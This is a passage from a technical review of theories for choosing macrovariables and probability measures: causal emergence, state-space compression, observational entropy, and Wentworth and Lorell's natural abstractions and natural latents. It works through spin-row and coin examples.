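In its abstract, *Causal Emergence* attributes both problems to the averaging and to a maximum entropy distribution "extraneous to the system under investigation". In a report that the journal published, one of Eberhardt and Lee's referees agreed that the uniform distribution is arbitrary and that much of the theory depends on it. But the referee saw nothing wrong with using it to study a mechanism in its own right, as long as nobody takes the result to describe the system's actual activity.

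### The later versions of causal emergence

Hoel next responded by looking for the same effect in other measures of causation. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) calculated more than a dozen measures with three different distributions over causes. Coarse descriptions could score higher in every combination of measure and distribution except the one Aaronson had pointed out, which was effective information with the distribution that the system itself produces.

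*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) drops effective information as the main score. Effective information is log₂ n, where n is the number of states, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how reliably causes and effects determine each other. The new theory uses only that factor. Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each scale but no longer requires it, because coarse descriptions can score higher even when the macrostates inherit their probabilities from the microstates.

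The four-state system confirms this. With inherited probabilities, both descriptions have 0.81 bits of effective information. Dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives the microstates a score of 0.41, and dividing by log₂ 2 = 1 gives the macrostates 0.81. The gain now comes from dividing the same information by a smaller number, rather than from changing the distribution. In Hoel's version without logarithms, the scores are 0.33 and 1, and the macrostates gain because the next state's group is easier to predict than the state itself. Someone who thinks a description should get credit for predicting more detail will not accept either gain as evidence for the macrostates.

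The 2025 theory also adds a filter to address the charge of ambiguity. Hoel starts the system in every microstate, compares the detailed and coarse descriptions over the next five steps, and discards any partition for which they disagree. The filter removes all three two-part partitions of the three-state chain, including {1} and {2, 3}, which is Markovian only with the right weights. The partition of the four-state system into {1, 2, 3} and {4} passes. Because the test covers each starting state separately, the result doesn't depend on a measure. Hoel argues that a coarse description that passes is valid, but that we still need a score to find out whether it adds anything.

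Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the theory to all the partitions of a system. An eight-state system has 4,140 of them. They compare each partition's score with the best score among the finer partitions below it, and keep every partition that improves on it. They use a uniform distribution at each scale. In the four-state system, the partition {1, 2}, {3}, {4} scores 0.58, an improvement of 0.17 on the microstates, and {1, 2, 3}, {4} scores 1, a further improvement of 0.42. They keep both, along with the two other partitions that merge two of the mixing states. The theory therefore no longer selects a single partition and measure, but gives a hierarchy of descriptions, each with its own measure.

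According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work on effective information requires the macrostates to predict the microstates to a set accuracy as well as score highly. This prevents the search from choosing a partition that scores well only because it discards most of the system's behaviour.

### State-space compression

A scientist who wants to predict something specific has another way to compare descriptions. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, propose choosing the macrostates that give accurate predictions at the lowest cost. They call this state-space compression. The total cost has three parts:

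- the average error in predicting a chosen quantity, such as the centre of mass of a flock of birds,
- the cost of computing how the macrostates change and what they imply for that quantity,
- the cost of finding the initial macrostate, for example by measuring it.

The scientist chooses the macrostates, a rule for how they change, and a rule that turns them into predictions. The macrostates don't have to be Markovian, but Wolpert and colleagues expect good ones often will be, at least approximately.

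The optimisation takes everything else as given, including how the microstates move, which quantity to predict, how to measure errors, and how much each future moment matters. It also needs a prior distribution over the initial microstate, because the average error depends on how often each microstate occurs. Wolpert and colleagues say that a scientist sets this prior, even if only implicitly, whereas nature may set the transition probabilities.

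Changing the prior can change which macrostates are best, even if the dynamics, the quantity to predict and the penalties stay the same. Suppose we want to predict whether the four-state system will be in state 4 at the next step. Each wrong prediction has a penalty of 1, and using two macrostates instead of one adds a penalty of 0.1. With the macrostates {1, 2, 3} and {4}, we never make a mistake. With only one macrostate, we have to make the same prediction every time. If state 4 has a prior probability of 1/4, the best constant prediction is "no", which is wrong a quarter of the time, so two macrostates have a lower expected penalty. If its prior probability is 1/20, one macrostate has a lower expected penalty.

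The weighting of future moments can matter just as much. To predict the staggered magnetisation over the next hundred random swaps, one should measure its present value. That value is almost useless for predicting the magnetisation ten billion swaps from now, because it shows only whether the later count will be even or odd.

State-space compression avoids circularity because it has a rule F that takes a measure and returns macrovariables, but no rule that derives the measure from them. The macrovariables it returns are therefore only as good as the prior measure it is given. If a physicist obtains that prior by maximising entropy for a given average energy, they have chosen energy as a macrovariable before the compression is optimised.

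### Observational entropy and inference from measurements

John von Neumann defined the standard entropy of a quantum state, but warned that it doesn't behave like thermodynamic entropy, because it stays constant when an isolated gas expands. As Bai and colleagues recount, he introduced a second quantity that includes the information lost in a macroscopic measurement. Physicists have recently revived and generalised it under the name observational entropy. It has the same form as Tsuruyama's formula in the first section, −Σ pᵢ ln (pᵢ / Vᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of macrostate i and Vᵢ is its size. *Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026) splits the formula into −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is the uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in, and Σ pᵢ ln Vᵢ, which is the average Boltzmann entropy of the macrostates.

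We can also ask how much of the original probability distribution someone could recover from the measurement alone. For a classical system partitioned into macrostates, the procedure has two steps.

1. Measure the macrostate many times to find the probability p(A) of each macrostate A.
2. Spread p(A) over the microstates in A in proportion to a prior distribution γ, as Bayes's theorem requires.

The coarse-grained distribution is therefore

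ρ̃(x) = p(A) γ(x) / γ(A),

for each microstate x in A, where γ(A) is the total prior probability of A. With a uniform prior, this is Gibbs's averaging over cells. A distribution is macroscopic if the procedure leaves it unchanged, so that ρ̃ = ρ. *On the generic increase of observational entropy in isolated systems* (2024) defines macroscopic states in this way for the uniform prior, and Nagasawa, Wakakuwa and colleagues (2025), in *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations*, extend the definition to any prior.

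By the formula, ρ is macroscopic exactly when it is proportional to the prior γ within each macrostate, whatever the probabilities of the macrostates. If we measure total magnetisation and the prior is uniform, the macroscopic distributions are those that depend only on the number of up-spins, such as the one under which each spin is independently up with probability 0.9. If the prior instead makes odd-numbered spins up with probability 0.9 and even-numbered ones up with probability 0.1, neither that distribution nor the uniform one is macroscopic.

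Bai and colleagues find a related division in their generalised entropy. In the classical case, if the prior is uniform within each macrostate, its probabilities for the macrostates have no effect, because the measurement gives the true ones. If the prior varies within macrostates, the entropy also depends on details that the measurement doesn't give. For a prior that describes a system at a fixed temperature, the missing detail is the average energy, which physicists often assume they know.

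### Why a fixed point always exists

The prior is always macroscopic. If ρ = γ, then p(A) = γ(A), and the formula for ρ̃ gives back γ(x). Nagasawa and colleagues show that this also holds for every quantum measurement and prior, even if the measurement would disturb the prior, so every such pair has at least one fixed state.

This makes existence a very weak test of a pair. Any prior would pass, even if we measured the number of up-spins at prime-numbered sites. The fixed-state condition is also weaker than the maximum entropy circle, which requires the measure to come from the chosen macrovariable. Here, a prior built from staggered magnetisation passes even if we measure total magnetisation.

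For some measurements, the prior is the only fixed state. Nagasawa and colleagues give an example that amounts to reading a two-valued variable with an instrument that is right two thirds of the time. Suppose the prior gives the values 0 and 1 equal probability, and let q be the actual probability of 0. Reading the instrument and applying Bayes's theorem changes q to

(4 + q) / 9.

If the value is certainly 0, so that q = 1, one round gives 5/9 and a second gives 41/81, or about 0.506. Each round divides the distance from 1/2 by nine, so only q = 1/2 stays fixed. If the prior probability of 0 is 0.8 instead, the rule becomes (20 + 2q)/27 and the only fixed value is 0.8, so the procedure returns whichever prior we gave it.

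Nagasawa and colleagues prove that a measurement and a prior together determine a unique sharp measurement, meaning one whose outcomes never overlap. This sharp measurement gives the finest grouping of the original outcomes that is sharp and compatible with the prior. They call the sharp measurement and the prior together an inferential reference frame, and use it to identify all the macroscopic states.

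In the non-quantum case, we can find this grouping by joining any two outcomes that the same microstate can produce. If the instrument identifies the macrostate without error, no microstate produces two outcomes, and the theorem gives back the partition we started with. If an instrument that counts up-spins is sometimes wrong by one, however, a row with 500 up-spins can give a reading of 500 or 501, a row with 501 can give 501 or 502, and so on, so all the readings join into a single group. The prior is again the only distribution that is exactly macroscopic, although others come close if their ratio to the prior changes slowly with the number of up-spins. Requiring an exact fixed point is therefore of little use for instruments with small errors, and physicists would need to decide how close to a fixed point a distribution must be to count as macroscopic.

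Schindler and colleagues use a maximum entropy prior. If the constraint is the average of the measured quantity and the reference measure is uniform, this prior is uniform within each macrostate. Each choice of macrovariable then has a matching prior, as in Jaynes's version of the circle, and the fixed states are the same as for the uniform prior.

A stronger requirement is that macroscopic distributions stay macroscopic as the system evolves. Nagasawa and colleagues define a class of operations with this property. If the prior is uniform and we measure total magnetisation, random swaps of neighbouring spins belong to this class, because they don't change a distribution that depends only on the number of up-spins.

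The same swaps fail if we measure staggered magnetisation. Suppose the row starts in the alternating arrangement, which is a macroscopic state because no other arrangement shares its macrostate. One random swap produces one of 999 equally likely arrangements, all in the same new macrostate. But that macrostate contains 499,500 arrangements, and a macroscopic distribution would have to give them all equal probability. The distribution after the swap has an entropy of ln 999, or about 6.9, while its observational entropy is ln 499,500, or about 13.1.

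If aligned neighbours flip together instead, staggered magnetisation satisfies the requirement and total magnetisation does not. For reversible rules such as these, with a uniform prior, the requirement is equivalent to strong lumpability. The two trivial partitions, with all the microstates in one macrostate or each in its own, therefore also satisfy it. Ruling these out requires a further criterion, such as the penalties for error and computation in state-space compression.

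## 2020 to 2023: natural abstraction and the source of its probabilities

People tend to describe a gas by its temperature and a bottle by its position, and to leave out much the same details. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), thinks the structure of the world explains this agreement. His natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, is that many different kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same abstractions, mostly the ones humans already use. In his account, these abstractions consist mainly of information about one part of the world that is still relevant far away.

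Wentworth's evidence includes how children learn words. A one-megabyte image has about 8 million bits, so a learner with no preference among the possible ways of sorting such images into apples and non-apples would need around 2^8,000,000 labelled examples, whereas babies need one or two. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) accept that humans share many abstractions but regard this as only weak evidence about minds in general. Wentworth also looked for mathematical support, starting with relevance at a distance.

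### Information that matters far away

In *Public Static* (2020), Wentworth considered defining a high-level model by the questions it can answer about a detailed system. He noticed that if we choose the questions by looking at the model, anything would count as a model of anything, because we would ask only about matters on which it happens to carry information. This is a degenerate circle in the sense of the first section. Wentworth avoided it by deciding in advance to ask about things far away.

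Let X be the detailed state of one part of a system, and Y the state of everything that isn't nearby. A summary f(X) keeps all the information that matters far away if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* adds a condition about interventions. If we change X without changing f(X), its effects far away must stay the same. Someone planning a long drive can decide to reach the highway by noon and work out the local streets later, because the rest of the trip doesn't depend on which streets they take.

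This definition is a rule of type F, as defined in the first section, since it takes a probability distribution P and returns a macrovariable f. It also requires us to specify which variables are near one another.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the way information passes through the physical world to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next and errors accumulate. Information about a toaster's temperature, for example, reaches someone across the room through successive layers of air. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that the two are independent given the blanket. For a gas in a closed box, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive times.

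Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, ... the layers it passes through. The argument has four steps.

1. Each layer depends on M₀ only through the layer before it, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) can never increase with n.
2. Mutual information is never negative. If it is finite at the start, it must therefore approach a limit.
3. The loss at each step equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), which is what Mₙ could still tell someone who already knows Mₙ₊₁. The losses have a finite sum, so they shrink to zero.
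4. When the loss is exactly zero, P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of successive layers that can occur.

If fₙ(m) is the distribution of M₀ given Mₙ = m, the last step becomes fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. Information that degrades at a steady rate is eventually lost. For example, if each player reverses a yes-or-no message one time in ten, the twentieth player has it right only 50.6 per cent of the time.

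The constraint may hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in the length of every cut. The average length of the 2ⁿ strings in layer n differs from the original length by an error with variance σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ). This variance stays below σ², so the average carries some information about the original length through any number of layers.

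The average does this only because of how the errors are distributed. If they follow the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution with scale σ, the error of the average grows to nσ after n layers. In the limit, the average contains no information about the original length, though other functions of the lengths still contain some. The strings and the order of cutting are the same in both cases, so the probabilities determine which macrovariable retains that information.

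The row of spins shows the same dependence. If the layers are successive snapshots of the row, the surviving variable is whichever magnetisation the spins' update rule conserves. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a more formal version, makes the dependence explicit by starting from a set of possible outcomes with a given probability distribution.

One commenter on Wentworth's post called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since P(M₀ | Mₙ) obviously contains everything we can learn about M₀ from Mₙ. The theorem does prove that these distributions converge, but it doesn't show that they reduce to something as simple as a temperature. The result also depends on which blankets we draw. In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, imagines a house with one antenna beaming *The Simpsons* and another beaming the residents' heart rates in a different direction. Wentworth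 agrees that blankets drawn in different directions can give different abstractions.

### Maximum entropy from repeated mixing

The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem links short summaries of independent data to exponential families, which are also the distributions obtained by maximizing entropy. Wentworth hoped to show that a system's details have a distribution of this form given its natural abstractions, and he offered two arguments for this in *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022).

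The first uses the chain of blankets. Moving one layer further away changes what we can infer about the original message by the formula

P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) = Σ P(M₀ | Mₙ) P(Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁),

where the sum runs over the values of Mₙ. Each step therefore mixes several distributions into one, and a mixture has at least as much entropy as its components have on average. Because mixing is linear, the quantities it can preserve are averages of functions f(M₀). Wentworth expects everything else to become as uncertain as possible, so that far from the source

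P(M₀ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₀) e^(λ·f(M₀)) / Z,

where λ depends on Mₙ and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Wentworth calls this a hand-wavy argument rather than a proof, though he checked the result by computer on small systems. He thinks its main shortcoming is that information travels along a single line of blankets. The argument therefore can't show that f is a sum of local terms, as the energy of a gas is.

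The factor P(M₀) appears because Wentworth maximises entropy relative to a prior distribution for M₀. He adds that including it shouldn't matter, because the prior should give rise to a conserved quantity anyway. For the row of spins with random swaps, this holds for every prior that the swaps leave unchanged, since such a prior depends only on the number of up-spins.

It isn't true of other priors. Suppose each odd-numbered spin starts up with probability 0.9 and each even-numbered one with probability 0.1, and after a very long time we find 500 spins up. The correct distribution for the starting row is the prior restricted to rows with 500 up-spins, which has an entropy of about 321. If we leave out the prior, all those rows become equally likely and the entropy is 689.5. The swaps erase the evidence about which row was the starting one, but they don't change the rows' prior probabilities,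 so a physicist has to supply a measure before using this argument to obtain one.

### Maximum entropy from resampling

The second argument, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), doesn't use a chain of blankets. Wentworth proposes that a good abstraction is one we can read off from many different places. For example, we can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small chunk of it, but we can learn almost nothing about atoms on the other side from one atom's vibration.

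To find redundant information, we repeatedly pick a variable at random and redraw its value from its distribution given all the others. Redrawing a variable erases information that only it carried, but information that many variables share can be restored from the rest.

Wentworth then applies his generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. It covers variables that influence one another through a sparse network, in which each has only a few direct neighbours. If a few numbers summarise everything these variables reveal about an unknown parameter, most of the distribution must have the form

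m(x) e^(λ·Σ fᵢ(x)) / Z,

where each fᵢ involves only a variable and its neighbours, and λ depends on the parameter. Wentworth treats the system before resampling as the unknown parameter and the system afterwards as the data. If the surviving information is low-dimensional and the resampled system has the same sparse network, the theorem gives sums of local terms, which the mixing argument could not.

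He lists two main shortcomings. The theorem allows a limited number of exceptional variables that don't fit the exponential form. Also, resampling and the Telephone Theorem agree in the ideal limit but may give different abstractions once we allow approximation. He had no efficient way to check this in large systems.

Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner about a more serious problem, an error in his proof that the resampled system keeps the sparse network. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the whole statement about maximum entropy is false.

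Even a correct proof would not determine which local terms to add up. Resampling the row of 1,000 spins under five different measures shows this. In the last four, one coin toss decides whether the biased spins have a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of being up, and the other spins are fair. In the third row of the table, these two chances are swapped at even-numbered sites.

| Measure on the row | What still reveals the coin toss after long resampling |
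|---|---|
| Each spin up with probability 0.9, no coin | There is no toss to reveal |
| Coin biases all spins the same way | Total magnetisation |
| Coin biases odd and even sites in opposite ways | Staggered magnetisation |
| Coin biases only the 168 prime-numbered sites | Number of up-spins at those sites |
| Coin biases only site 1 | Nothing |

The spin at site 1 fails the resampling test for an abstraction because no other spin carries the same information. But the sum over the prime-numbered sites passes as readily as the sum over the whole row. Each of the three variables that pass is a sum of local terms and belongs to a measure of the exponential form, with the coin flip determining λ. If Wentworth's argument had worked, it would therefore have linked macrovariables and measures in a circle nearly as permissive as Jaynes's. A macrovariable would have to carry redundant information,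 but otherwise it would be whichever sum we had used to write down the measure.

How long the resampling runs also matters, because in a finite row where every arrangement is possible, enough resampling destroys all information about the starting arrangement. When the coin biases all the spins, this typically takes more than 10²²³ redraws, so information about the coin toss survives for any practical purpose.

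### Filan's question about determinism

All these definitions begin with a probability distribution, and Filan asked Wentworth where it comes from. Filan accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which physics is deterministic and different initial states always lead to different later states.

Wentworth began with the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction, so a tiny initial uncertainty soon makes the positions unpredictable. Filan asked why anyone in a deterministic world would be uncertain about the initial positions. Wentworth answered that instruments have limited precision. The marks on a ruler are only so close together, and nobody can see a nanometre's difference in a ball's position.

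Filan objected that the laws of motion never merge two states into one. Wentworth replied that the many-to-one function he had in mind maps the system's state to the observer's observations, not to a future state of the system.

But such a function is a macrovariable, so Wentworth's answer starts with a coarse-graining that groups the balls' possible arrangements by what the observer sees. The observer's uncertainty depends on this grouping. The probability distribution describes that uncertainty, and the natural abstractions are derived from the distribution.

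The partition doesn't determine the distribution either. A ruler may show that a ball is between two marks, but the observer still has to decide how probable each position between them is. Wentworth suggests measuring an observer's information by comparing many of the observer's guesses with someone else's nanometre-scale readings. This could provide frequencies, but only for positions as the finer instrument groups them and for balls that someone set up in a particular way.

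### How far chaos helps

Chaos can make the exact choice of distribution unimportant. An example is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Suppose an observer's starting distribution has density 2x, which makes numbers near 1 much more likely than numbers near 0. After ten steps the density differs from uniform by at most 0.1 per cent. Any other smooth starting density also becomes nearly uniform, so observers with different smooth priors soon make nearly the same predictions.

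This works only if the prior is spread out smoothly relative to ordinary length. If each binary digit of the starting number is independently 1 with probability 0.9, the distribution never changes, and the number has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding one half at every step. We can dismiss this prior because it puts all its probability on a set of zero length, but that reason already assumes length as the measure. Area had the same role for the chaotic map of the square in the section on lumpability.

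Chaos also can't create uncertainty from nothing, because it only multiplies the uncertainty already present. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks.

Filan said that if later positions depend so sensitively on earlier ones, the balls are an excellent record of how they started, and asked why an observer's brain isn't an equally good one. Wentworth replied that chaos makes things record only very particular details. The ten leading binary digits of a system's state after a hundred steps depend on digits far down in its initial state, and ten digits can't contain all the information in a hundred.

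In the doubling example, the leading ten digits after 100 steps are digits 101 to 110 of the starting number. An instrument that read only those ten digits would let us forecast the result perfectly. Real instruments don't work like this, and Heninger notes in a comment on Wentworth's *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?* (2023) that we can usually measure the leading digits without the later ones. The loss of information in Wentworth's argument therefore depends on both chaos and instruments that group neighbouring positions, and this grouping is itself a coarse-graining.

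### How far the observer's size helps

Wentworth's last answer was that observers are part of the world they observe. A person contains thousands of moles of atoms, and the rest of the universe contains vastly more. The states of the person's atoms can't encode the states of all the others unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure.

This shows that an embedded observer must group some microstates together, which is a better reason for coarse-graining than the limited precision of current instruments. But it doesn't determine which microstates to group. Ten bits of memory can hold the total magnetisation of 1,000 spins or their staggered magnetisation, since each has 1,001 possible values, or the ten digits that would forecast the doubling number. Which of these the observer records depends on how it interacts with the system, as in Rovelli's account.

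Filan then asked whether the universe's initial state had low entropy and was therefore easy to encode. Wentworth wasn't aware that it had, and the conversation moved on. Low entropy doesn't always mean a short description, which weakens the objection. A row with 900 up-spins has a fairly low entropy of 321.9 when we group arrangements by total magnetisation, but someone who knows the number of up-spins would still need about 464 bits to identify the exact arrangement. An observer could encode everything only if the initial macrostate were extremely small, and its size depends on the macrovariables used to define it.

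If different observers must converge on the same abstractions, the choice of instrument shouldn't matter much. But in the section on Shalizi and Moore, an instrument that showed only whether two neighbouring spins agreed hid the direction of the magnetisation. In his reply to Filan, Wentworth explains why observers use probabilities, but he doesn't show that their different probabilities lead to the same macrovariables.

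### What the 2023 review proved and disputed

Chan, Lang and Jenner proved the Telephone Theorem for any Markov chain of discrete or absolutely continuous variables. They showed that the distributions P(M₀ | Mₙ) converge even when no step conserves information exactly. They also proved the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, apart from some technical conditions, and extended it to networks without causal direction. The results on redundant information remained sketches.

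One of their criticisms is that every version of the theory requires a third choice, besides the partition and the measure, of how to divide the system into separate variables. This choice can change the result. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of the origin, so each particle's position gives some information about the other's. This redundancy disappears if we describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles.

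The spin row gives an exact version. Suppose the 1,000 spins are either all up or all down, with equal probability. If each variable is one spin, resampling a spin never changes it, because the other 999 determine its value. We can also describe the row by the first spin and 999 records of whether each later spin agrees with the one before it. The records are always "agree" and give no information about the first spin, so resampling that spin once loses the direction of the whole row. The microstates and their probabilities are the same in both descriptions.

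Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, and that variables shouldn't mix distant places. This counts against the second description of the row, in which the direction of the last spin depends on all 1,000 variables. One reviewer was sceptical, since physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass. The total and staggered magnetisations are both sums over single sites, so a preference for local variables gives no reason to choose one over the other.

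Wentworth agreed with another criticism, that the theorems describe infinite distances while people use abstractions at finite ones. The rotation speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. He later acknowledged that the finite case was harder than he expected. After relying mainly on the Telephone Theorem for about a year and a half, he proposed a different foundation in *The Lightcone Theorem* in May 2023.

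The reviewers also objected to Wentworth's claim that the theorem had "basically proven" that low-dimensional summaries are enough for most physical systems. In slides on abstraction, he had presented it as an empirical finding that we can choose chunks of the world whose summaries are low-dimensional. The theorem places no limit on how much information survives. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited, and that his experience of physics had led him to assume conserved information would be low-dimensional, which is arguably untrue in general. The row of spins in which three aligned neighbours flip together is a counterexample, because all the information in its long conserved string survives in the limit.

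## 2024 and 2025: natural latents and what their theorems take as given

Wentworth's arguments about blankets and resampling concerned what survives over great distances or after long times. He and David Lorell then developed a theory that works without such limits and needs only two parts of a system. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the unknown bias of a repeatedly tossed coin. Wentworth and Lorell ask when two people who make the same predictions can be sure that their latents correspond.

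### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system. A variable M mediates between them if they are independent given M. A variable R is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph if every patch shows it. A natural latent is a redundant variable that also mediates between the parts.

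Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. Given a mediator M, the two parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both are equal to the redundant variable R, so R is independent of itself given M. A variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value, so R has only one possible value once M is known.

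Real systems seldom meet these conditions exactly. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | M), the information the parts still share once we know M. The redundancy errors are H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), the average uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one part. We can then bound H(R | M) in two steps.

1. H(R | M) = I(R; X₂ | M) + H(R | M, X₂), and the last term is at most H(R | X₂).
2. I(R; X₂ | M) is at most I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁), because someone who already knows M and X₁ can learn at most H(R | X₁) from R.

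Together these give

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂),

so small errors in the conditions lead to only a small error in the conclusion.

Two natural latents for the same pair of parts determine each other, because each is both a mediator and redundant. But an exact natural latent exists only if the parts satisfy some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given that shared value.

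### When one person's latent determines another's

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. For the converse, suppose every mediator Bob could choose determines Alice's latent. Bob could choose X₁ itself, because X₂ is independent of X₁ once we know X₁, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

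The theorem has four premises:

- X₁ and X₂ have a joint probability distribution.
- Alice and Bob agree on that distribution, though they may disagree about other things.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- Each of their latents accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

In the notation of the first section, natural latents define a rule F that takes a measure and a division into parts and returns a macrovariable. When F returns one, it is unique apart from relabelling, which most of the earlier rules don't guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell supply no rule G that goes from the macrovariable back to the measure, so their proof isn't circular. A circle can arise only when someone applies the theorem to a distribution they wrote down with the macrovariable in mind.

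### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the first theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The two medians usually agree, and someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median. If this uncertainty is counted as an error for each batch, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

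The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits, and nearly all of it comes from biases within a few percentage points of one half, where either outcome could be the majority.

The median is redundant but contains at most one bit, so it captures only part of the information the batches share. To find out how much information they share and where it comes from, we can replace the flips with two blocks of 1,000 spins.

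### Two blocks of 1,000 spins

If all 2²⁰⁰⁰ arrangements are equally likely, the two blocks are independent. A constant is then a natural latent, and no informative variable is redundant. The same is true if each spin is up with a known probability of 0.9.

Now let every spin have the same unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The number of up-spins in one block is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000, so its entropy is log₂ 1001, or 9.97 bits. The total for both blocks is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2,000, so its entropy is 10.97 bits. Given the total, the split between the blocks adds 5.09 bits on average. The two counts therefore have a joint entropy of 16.05 bits, and the information they share is 2 × 9.97 − 16.05, or about 3.88 bits.

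| Measure on the two blocks | Information they share | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| All arrangements equally likely | 0 | A constant |
| Each spin up with probability 0.9 | 0 | A constant |
| Same unknown bias for every spin | 3.88 bits | The bias, approximately |
| Opposite unknown biases at odd and even sites | 3.88 bits | The staggered bias, approximately |
| Exactly 1,000 of the 2,000 spins up | 5.53 bits | The number of up-spins in the first block |

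The shared information comes entirely from the spread of probability over the bias. If we know that the bias is between 0.49 and 0.51, the shared information falls from 3.88 bits to about 0.01. As with resampling, whether we spread the probability over the ordinary bias or the staggered bias also determines which magnetisation the latent corresponds to.

In the last row of the table, we fix the total magnetisation exactly, so the number of up-spins in one block determines the number in the other. The blocks are independent given either number. Either number is therefore an exact natural latent, but it describes how the up-spins are divided between the blocks, while the total magnetisation is a known constant. The dependence between the blocks nearly vanishes if they are small parts of a larger system. Two blocks of 1,000 spins in a row of a million with a fixed total share less than a millionth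 of a bit of information.

The bias is a natural latent only after rounding, since no block reveals it exactly. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* says of a similar example, with two batches of 1,000 die rolls, that each batch fixes the bias "to reasonable precision". If we round by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands, one block of spins leaves about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about which band the bias is in, and the blocks still share about 0.97 bits of information given the band. With 100 bands, the blocks share only about 0.02 bits given the band, but one block leaves 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the band.

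The size of the parts also matters. A single spin reveals very little about the bias, so if every spin is a separate part, the bias isn't redundant. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a die. They can weaken redundancy to require only that any 999 rolls reveal the bias, but their error bound grows with the number of parts, so they recommend dividing the rolls into two batches of 500.

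### The temperature of a gas

In the gas example from the first section, temperature is only an approximate natural latent. Each chunk of gas gives a very precise but not exact estimate of it, and Wentworth and Lorell rely on chaos to make well-separated chunks nearly independent once we know the temperature.

The observer's uncertainty about the temperature plays the same role as the spread over the bias. If a thermostat keeps the gas at a known 300 kelvin, the chunks of an ideal gas are already independent and temperature isn't an informative latent. If the observer is also unsure how much gas is in the container, the chunks share information about density, and the latent has to include density as well. With Jaynes's two kinds of argon, the latent could also include the proportion of A1 to A2, but only for an observer who knows that there are two kinds.

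The spread need not be arbitrary. Rooms differ in temperature, and two observers who measure enough rooms will come to agree on how often each temperature occurs. Temperature then accounts for a real correlation between distant chunks of air. But the frequencies depend on which samples the observers group together. If the samples are a thousand containers attached to the same thermostat, the correlation disappears, although the molecules obey the same laws. The natural latent describes how the samples in a collection vary, so temperature is a natural latent only if the physicist chooses a collection in which it varies.

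### Earlier and later states

Wentworth and Lorell's example of timescale separation requires much weaker assumptions about the measure. The two parts are the initial and final states of a Markov chain that runs long enough to mix everything except one conserved component. As the section on lumpability showed, such a component screens off the early state from the late one, and either state determines it, so it is an approximate natural latent.

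If all arrangements of the row of 1,000 spins are equally likely, its left and right halves at any one time share no information. But the whole row at the start shares 6.0 bits with the whole row ten billion random swaps later, and the natural latent for these two is the total magnetisation. If aligned neighbours flip together instead of spins being swapped, the natural latent is the staggered magnetisation.

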